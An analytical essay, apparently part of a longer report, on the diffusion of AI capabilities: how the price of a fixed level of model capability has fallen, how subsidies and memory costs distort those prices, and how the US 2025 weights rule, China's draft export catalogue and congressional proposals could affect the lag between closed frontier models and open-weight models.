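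Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) use a *hedonic index*, a method that economists developed for products such as computers, which improve quickly. Instead of following the cheapest model, it fits a relationship between price and quality across many models on sale. In Zhu's version,

log price = *a* + *b* × capability + month effect

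The month effects show how the price of equally capable models changes over time.

| Study | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Three years to 2025 | Tokens, at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole test, at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | A question, at a fixed score | 13 times |
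| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | Tokens, adjusted for quality | 3.4 times |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens, adjusted for quality | 1.7 times |

A hedonic index should fall more slowly than the lowest price, because most buyers and sellers don't trade at that price. But this can explain only part of the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest tokens from models above a set capability, and their price fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. The rest must come from the choice of scores and dates, and from how many tokens each model needs. Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so the index can't be used to confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

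The direction of a price series is a better signal of slowing diffusion than its level. All of the decline in Zhu's index came in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index rose by about 5 percent, with an interval from a 17 percent fall to a 32 percent rise. At its average rate over the whole period it would have fallen 26 percent, which is outside that interval, so the pause was probably real.

### Where the fall comes from

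Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the price decline. They attributed the fall in open-weight prices to technology alone, because competition among hosting companies should keep those prices close to the cost of running the models. They attributed any faster fall among all models to thinner profit margins. They then divided the open-weight figure by the improvement in chips and attributed the remainder to better methods.

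| Test | Total fall per year | Thinner margins | Better chips | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME mathematics problems | 11.7 times | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The factors in each row multiply to give the total. Methods are the largest estimated cause on both tests, but the estimates in the margins column are uncertain. For AIME, the 90 percent interval is 5.3 to 25.9 times for all models and 1.9 to 11.3 times for open-weight models. These intervals overlap so much that thinner margins may have contributed nothing.

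That column could also mean that closed developers have found cheaper ways to run models and kept them secret, which would make closed prices fall faster than open ones even with constant margins. Pilz and colleagues similarly note that, in training, large companies often discover improvements first and some design their own chips. The distinction matters for diffusion because a growing stock of secret methods would hold followers back, while falling margins have little to do with how quickly followers learn.

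The chip factor may be too low. It reflects how much arithmetic a dollar buys, but serving a model also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. These figures are totals for all chips sold, not prices, but they imply that newer chips are better at serving agents than their arithmetic speed indicates. If so, some of the gains listed in the table under methods came from chips.

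Smaller models belong in the methods column because better training data, distillation and new designs let a small model do what once took a large one. Zhu's index falls in steps when new models arrive, while models already on sale barely change in price. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano and mini account for nearly all of the fall in May 2025, and GPT-5 nano and mini account for about two thirds of the fall in September. All four are closed models, but the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 accounts for about a third of the fall in February.

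*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found that small models did most to cut costs on basic arithmetic problems, while progress came from large models on questions that need a lot of knowledge and from reasoning models on hard mathematics.

Margins seem to have shrunk in 2026. PYMNTS reports that the three largest AI companies all lowered prices within weeks of one another that summer. OpenAI cut the price of a model already on sale by 80 percent, which is hard to explain by new chips, though it may also have found a cheaper way to run the model.

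### The price of the best model

The price of the highest score is rising even as the price of a given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a test on whichever model held the record cost 3 to 18 times more each year. Record holders are larger and reason for longer. If the computing used to answer questions gets 10 times cheaper per unit but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get one of o3's results on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

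This estimate rests on only five to seven record holders per test, so the exact rate is unreliable, though the direction is more credible. Holding the cost of running the test constant removes roughly half of the progress over time on GPQA Diamond. The effect was much smaller on AIME and on fixing software bugs.

Gundlach and colleagues worry that only people and organizations with large budgets will use the best models. Epoch AI is less concerned about the expense of long reasoning, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so quickly that the expense may not last. These views can both be right, since a small firm may never be able to afford whichever model is best at the time for everyday work, but may still get the same performance cheaply a year later.

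### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

Developers behind the frontier who want to build their own model care about the cost of training, which falls more slowly than the price of use. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, according to Pilz and colleagues, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a similar rate, at which better methods alone would reduce the H100 chips needed for a training run from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024.

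Using 13 instead of 3.6 in the catch-up formula would therefore be a mistake. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, it would cut the estimated wait from 22 months to 11.

Pilz and colleagues argue that such savings let more developers reach an existing capability but usually leave the leader ahead, because its money goes further too. The leader also tends to spend more. Pilz and colleagues cite a cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, which is 22 times the figure for GPT-3, or a rise of about 2.8 times a year. If a follower's budget had stayed fixed while costs fell by 3.6 times a year, its wait would have grown each year by

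log 2.8 / log 3.6 ≈ 0.8 years

Although efficiency improved quickly throughout the period, a follower with a fixed budget would still have fallen almost ten months further behind every year. Real followers have avoided this partly by raising their budgets.

The leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a *performance ceiling*, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would add little. Once a task reaches its ceiling, further cost reductions mainly benefit the followers. Tracking the price of a fixed capability is therefore most useful for tasks like sorting invoices, where an adequate model is all the user needs, and least useful where the user needs the best model available.

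Pilz and colleagues also note that leaders may keep customers after others catch up, for example by building a model into software that people already use. Followers would then have the capability but gain little business from it, which is a problem if they need revenue to train the next model.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini

When CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, it also compared the model's cost with that of an American one. It excluded US models that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. That left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar overall ability to V4 Pro.

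V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. The results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Prices per million tokens partly explain these differences.

| Type of token | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If an agent reads 100,000 tokens, all of them new, and writes 5,000, V4 Pro costs 19 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 10 cents. If the service has already stored 90 percent of the input, as often happens when an agent keeps returning to the same files, V4 Pro costs 3.6 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 3.7 cents. A model with a higher price per token can also cost less overall if it finishes the task in fewer tokens.

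CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so that neither would look cheap because it gave up early. This leaves out what each model spent on failures, which could be a large part of the total cost on the hacking puzzles, where both solved only 32 percent. CAISI also left out two of its nine tests, PortBench because the method couldn't handle its scoring and ARC-AGI-2 because technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run. Those were two of the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed the frontier most, so the comparison provides little evidence about cost on the hardest work.

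Still, the result is useful because the two models have similar ability and similar prices, but only one has open weights. If OpenAI halved the price of GPT-5.4 mini, that level of capability would become cheaper, but nobody would gain the ability to run or modify the model independently.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the developers of closed models less than it appears, because closed models are getting cheaper at every level of performance. If he is right, falling prices could slow diffusion. Open-weight developers would have to match the cuts or lose customers, and Lambert already expects them to run short of money before skill.

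### Distorted prices

Prices can fall because companies sell at a loss. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could buy as much as $14,000 of use at API prices. Most of the studies above use API prices, so they leave out this discount. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that API prices may include subsidies too.

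A constant subsidy would lower the price without changing how fast it falls, so only a growing subsidy could distort the rate. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Even if companies had gone from charging the full cost to a tenth of it over that period, the underlying cost would still have fallen 220-fold, or about sixfold a year. Subsidies could therefore account for a good part of the measured rate, but probably not all of it.

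Prices rise when introductory offers end. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after people had adopted them. The usage-weighted price of models already on sale rose by about 11 percent a year, even as a given level of capability got much cheaper.

Longer answers make prices per token misleading. Prices per question account for answer length but leave out failed attempts and the time people spend checking results, which are part of real work. Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

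Training on the test can make a fall in price look larger than it is. A small, cheap model that was trained on the questions may reach 75 percent without the ability that score used to indicate. Zhu found that six of nine tests behaved differently for newer models, in a way consistent with the questions having leaked into training data. Removing those six tests hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated annual fall in price from 53 percent to 30 percent under one way of handling measurement error. Under Zhu's main method, the estimate dropped from 40 percent to 29 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A price index is more sensitive to this problem than a leaderboard because it depends on how far apart models are, not only on their order.

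A shortage of memory chips, however, is raising the cost of AI servers. Nvidia's largest customers will pay over 15 percent more for them from early 2027, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kommersant's *Производители ИИ-серверов начали повышать цены по уже подписанным контрактам* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports surcharges of up to 45 percent on servers customers had already ordered.

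How much this matters depends on which estimate is right. If the whole 45 percent reached the price of answers, a 13-fold annual fall would cancel it out in

log 1.45 / log 13 ≈ 0.14 years

or less than two months. At Zhu's rate it would take almost nine. Memory prices may matter more to people who run open-weight models themselves. Meta's Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, and its owner has to buy all of it in advance, while a cloud company can spread the cost over many customers.

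So far the higher costs have not stopped token prices from falling. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. In November, chip rents rose and the average token price fell 39 percent in a month, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That average is weighted by use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, and the drop doesn't show that prices fell 39 percent at equal quality.

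### What a slower fall would show

A slower fall in prices would mean different things depending on its cause. If companies stopped undercutting each other or ended their subsidies, prices would level off, but developers behind the frontier would still catch up as fast as before. Open-weight developers might even benefit, because they could charge more for their own services. If memory became more expensive, any model would be harder to run, including one that people had already downloaded.

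Of the possible causes of a slower price decline, slower progress in methods would matter most for diffusion. If the cost of training fell by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 3.6, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need almost four years to reach the leader's present level, instead of 22 months. The leader would slow down as well, so the gap in ability might not grow, but each capability would take longer to spread.

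OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) suggested treating it as such a slowdown if training efficiency doubled only every five years. A slowdown that severe would be unmistakable, but the threshold is far too low for an early signal, since the halving in the example above would never trigger it.

The pause in Zhu's index in early 2026 is the closest thing to a test so far. On Raschka's measure, the lag shrank from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, whereas an analyst who took the pause as a warning in July would have expected the lag to grow. The pause looks like a false alarm for now, though the twelve-month window runs until July 2027.

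A better signal would use only the prices that independent hosting companies charge for open-weight models. Changes in closed developers' margins mostly don't affect these prices, and people can download every model in the series. Epoch AI has found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, and growth in that lag would also be worth watching. So would a growing price gap in which closed models became cheaper than open models with the same score. This could mean that closed developers were selling at a loss, but if the gap lasted after subsidies ended, they more likely had better methods that they weren't sharing.

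## Government limits on model weights: the US rule of 2025 and China's draft of 2026

A government can slow diffusion by forbidding a developer to publish a model, even if the developer had the money, chips and training data to build a competitive one. There is no clear public case of this happening to an open-weight language model, but the United States issued export controls on model weights in January 2025, and China proposed its own in October 2026.

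### Publishing, exporting and using

A limit on publishing model weights applies to the developer before anyone else has a copy. If it covers the leading open-weight developers, users everywhere wait longer for open-weight models with frontier capabilities.

An export limit governs where copies of unpublished weights may be sent, for example to a foreign data center that serves local customers. It mostly guards against theft, and it lengthens the diffusion lag only if publishing a model counts as exporting it.

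A limit on use applies to the people who would run a published model. The weights stay available, so the lag does not change, but fewer people benefit from them. The limit could still affect the lag later if the developer loses so many paying customers that it can't afford to build its next model.

### The compute threshold in the US rule

The US control on weights was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which concerned chips. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, calls it the first export control on AI model weights.

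The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train, and BIS would normally have refused one. The main exception let companies based in the United States or 18 friendly places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, keep the weights in most of the world if their data centers met security standards. The rule also covered closed weights that foreign developers had trained on chips subject to US export rules. Customers abroad could still use the models through apps and APIs.

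BIS chose training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. Developers set a compute budget before training, so they would know in advance whether they needed a license. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already in data centers around the world, and BIS thought it was too late to control them. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

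The security standards were meant to stop theft, which is also a form of diffusion. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a data center had to work out how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If the whole file could leak within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that answers prompts. For a file of 1.5 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3's weights, that speed is

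1.5 × 10¹² bytes / 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 95,000 bytes per second

which is far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

### How the exemption moved the threshold

The 2025 US rule did not apply to published weights, no matter how much compute the model took to train. The National Law Review explains that US export regulations generally don't cover published software and technology. The rule also stated that nothing in its security guidelines should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

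BIS then went further and tied the threshold for closed models to the best open one. A spy or a terrorist has no reason to steal a closed model that is weaker than a free download, so guarding it would only burden its developer. In effect, the threshold was

*T* = max(10²⁶, *C*open)

where *C*open is the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence.

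The table applies the rule to four later models, as if BIS had enforced it. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Licence needed to export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Open | No, published |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Closed | No, below the threshold |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Closed | No, below the threshold |
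| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Closed | Yes, at least until January 2026 |

If these estimates are right, the rule would have missed GPT-5, which was more capable than Grok 4.

Grok 4's status after January 2026 is unclear because BIS described the moving threshold in two ways. The rule's accompanying explanation exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 that month, so xAI could probably have exported Grok 4 freely under this description. But the regulation itself compared models by training operations, and Moonshot had needed only 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, so the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶ and Grok 4 would still have needed a licence. BIS seems to have assumed that equally capable models take roughly equal compute, which turned out to be badly wrong. It said it would consider better measures of capability.

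The exemption also covered private models built on published ones, as long as the company added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training, which is over three times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. The limit was higher if the best open models had used a great deal of compute.

Because the rule left every developer free to publish model weights, it could not directly lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Open models could affect the rule more than it could affect them. If they had caught up quickly and used enough compute to raise the threshold, the rule would have covered fewer closed models. Predicting slower diffusion from the "export controls on model weights" of January 2025 would have meant overlooking the exemption.

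### The withdrawal and the case for waiting

On May 13, 2025, two days before developers would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime. BIS did not formally repeal the control on weights until November 2026, so it stayed in the regulations for 18 months although nobody had to follow it.

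The exemption for open weights followed advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. In July 2024, the agency compared three policies: restricting powerful open-weight models, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* called for monitoring, with the government collecting evidence, building the ability to respond quickly, and keeping the option of restricting some kinds of weights later.

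The agency based this on *marginal risk*, the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools. NTIA found too little evidence of such risk to justify restrictions. It also warned that waiting for evidence had a weakness, since proof of a danger might arrive only after models with the dangerous capability already existed.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, directed agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, and said American ones could become a worldwide standard. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about most of the Diffusion Rule, but both declined to restrict open weights. That made a sudden American ban on publishing weights unlikely, though NTIA's advice had not ruled one out.

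### China's draft catalogue

China's leading developers publish many of their best models, so a Chinese limit on publishing could affect the lag much more than an American one. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

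The proposal that followed on October 16 was much milder than the strictest of these. China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The draft adds 40 entries, 23 of them on AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the 40 consist of 14 bans and 26 restrictions. Banned exports include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information systems.

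Few open-weight models would fit those descriptions, but the entries on cybersecurity could matter more. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A strong coding model can do some of both. If the ministries applied these entries to general-purpose models, developers might remove more hacking skill before release, as Moonshot has already done voluntarily, and the lag would grow mainly in that area.

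China's draft covers deploying a model abroad when it contains restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a line between transferring technology and providing access. The US rule drew nearly the same line. Both governments were willing to let foreigners use a capability through their companies' services but wanted a say in who could possess it.

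China's treatment of open releases is less clear than the American exemption. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A new model's weights are not public until the developer releases them, so the first release might need a licence if the model contains restricted technology, even though later downloads would be exempt. Simplified licensing would make little sense if all open releases were exempt. A quick and predictable licence would barely affect the lag, but officials could refuse to grant it.

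Since October 16, exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance. The public consultation closed on November 15, and the catalogue was still a draft in early December. The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country.

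Kimi K3.1 Pro was an early test of the registration duty, since Moonshot announced it a week after the draft came out. Moonshot published the weights on time, and the wait between announcement and release was almost the same as for Kimi K3. So either the duty did not apply to the release or complying with it took very little time.

A complete halt to Chinese publishing would be far more serious, but its effect would have a limit. If the best American open-weight models stayed 175 days behind the closed frontier, as they were on Raschka's measure in early December, they would reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level around February 23, 2027. By then the overall open-weight lag would have grown from three months to almost six, and it would stop growing. The increase would probably be larger, because some American developers build on Chinese models and would lose that help.

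### Washington's debate over Chinese models

In 2026, American officials have discussed limiting the use of Chinese weights more than limiting the publication of American ones. Kimi K3's release in July restarted the debate. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, cites an Axios report that parts of the administration had already sought de facto bans on foreign open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on the same report, says the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025. Officials were now considering limits on government purchases, as well as security warnings that would discourage companies from using the models without forbidding it.

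By November the leading idea was milder still. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the plan had much support. In Congress, two House committee chairmen are investigating companies that use Chinese models, and a bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

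Supporters of tougher limits fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also argues that risks remain when a company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. That is plausible, because a developer could train a hidden weakness into the weights, and it would remain wherever the model runs. Dependence is less of a concern for models that people have already downloaded, which Beijing can't take back, than for future versions, which it could keep inside China.

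Washington held back partly because new restrictions could anger both industry and Beijing, and because the administration generally opposes regulating AI. Chinese open-weight models are also cheaper than the best American closed ones and good enough for many jobs. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, though it says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved US providers. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

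A ban would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor built its Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" Qwen before using it. A broad definition would cover many products that American companies regard as their own, while a narrow one would let companies avoid the ban with a little extra training. The disclosure plan has the same problem, but a mistake there would cause a company some embarrassment rather than the loss of its product.

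If the United States banned Chinese models, the worldwide lag would not change, because the weights would still be available elsewhere. But law-abiding Americans would immediately have to switch to the best permitted open model, which in early December was almost six months behind the frontier. A ban on use should therefore count as slower diffusion within the country that adopts it, and analysts would need to report that country's lag separately.

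### Approval before release

Several proposals in Congress would let the government intervene before or after a model's release. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine this power with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws.

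Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none was law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most relevant of the three to diffusion, because it would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. He also wanted the law to require independent monitors inside all AI companies, instead of leaving this voluntary.

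The effect of an approval requirement on the lag would depend on which models needed approval. If only closed American models needed it, the review would delay their release, just as a longer period of secrecy would. This can shorten the measured lag without making the capability spread any faster.

If the law also covered American open-weight models, it would delay their release or prevent some from being released. The lag for everyone would hardly change as long as the best open-weight models came from China, where an American regulator could do little in practice to restrict them. The lag would grow if American developers took the lead, or if China restricted its own developers at the same time. Two modest laws could therefore have a large effect together, because users could no longer avoid one country's limits by turning to the other country's models.

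### Why nobody can recall published weights

Governments would have less reason to intervene before release if they could correct a mistake afterwards, but a developer can't close an open model again. Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes take

(1.5 × 10¹² × 8 bits) / 10⁹ bits per second = 12,000 seconds

or about three hours and twenty minutes, to download over a one-gigabit connection. By the time officials had met to discuss a problem, people in many countries would have copies.

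A government that orders a model withdrawn can still make download sites remove the files and forbid companies to host it. Few people own machines that can run a model the size of Kimi K3, so this would put it out of reach for many ordinary users in that country. It would work much less well against the main security concerns, which are foreign governments and criminal groups with their own machines.

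BIS argued in its 2025 rule that even a single leak of model weights would be serious enough to justify examining every export. It reasoned that someone with the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and that a terrorist group that obtained one copy might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

The same document also contains a good case for openness. Small research groups can study a published model's safety and develop defenses against AI attacks. Small companies can build products that large developers would not pursue, and BIS noted that many leading translation apps were built this way. Governments can test the model themselves. Leaked weights offer few of these benefits because mostly thieves use them. This difference explains why BIS treated leaks as extremely dangerous but still allowed publication, though it said only that the benefits outweighed the risks "for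 now".

Closed models have usually reached dangerous capabilities first, so officials could study a closed model and decide what to do before an open one matched it. From Claude Mythos Preview, they had almost seven months' notice of the hacking skills that later appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such notice partly answers NTIA's worry that evidence would come too late. But it is useful only if developers tell the government about their strongest models and the government can influence the developer that catches up, which in this case was in Beijing.

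### From a proposal to a stopped release

A legal limit on model weights can go through four stages: officials propose it, it becomes law, an agency enforces it, and a developer delays or abandons a release because of it. Each stage is better evidence of slower diffusion than the one before. Only the last slows diffusion, unless developers cancel releases earlier in anticipation of the limit.

| Measure | What it would limit | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
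|---|---|---|
| US control on closed weights | Exporting | Law, but never enforced and since repealed |
| China's draft catalogue | Exporting, possibly publishing | Proposal, with a registration duty already in force |
| US ban on Chinese models | Using | Discussion |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing | Bill in Congress |

Proposals are easy to observe and come early, but most never become law. Even a law can be a poor signal, as the US rule of January 2025 shows. The lag on the ECI did grow during 2025, but the growth must have had other causes, so it is fairer to count the rule as a false alarm than as a correct warning.

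The Chinese talks that began in June 2026 have not led to a slowdown so far. After Reuters reported on them in July, Moonshot and Alibaba published the weights of large new models, and the lag shrank on Raschka's measure. The twelve-month window for the July warning runs until July 2027, and the window for the October draft runs until October 2027.

Governments can also act without first publishing a proposal. The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 came without a bill or a public consultation, and Anthropic had to obey it immediately. The order concerned access to a closed service rather than model weights.

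Government pressure that stops a release may be hard to detect, because the developer can keep the model closed and give a commercial reason. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights on November 16, the day after China's consultation ended. The timing is very weak evidence of official pressure, because Alibaba had kept nearly all its earlier Max models closed too.

The wait between a model's launch and the release of its weights is a better indicator of a Chinese licensing rule. A shortage of chips or distilled data delays the launch itself, while a licence requirement for publishing would mostly delay the release of the weights afterwards. If the final catalogue took effect and the usual wait of 9 to 12 days grew to two or three months at several Chinese companies at once, the new rule would be the most likely cause. A single late release would be much weaker evidence, unless the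 developer said it was waiting for a licence.
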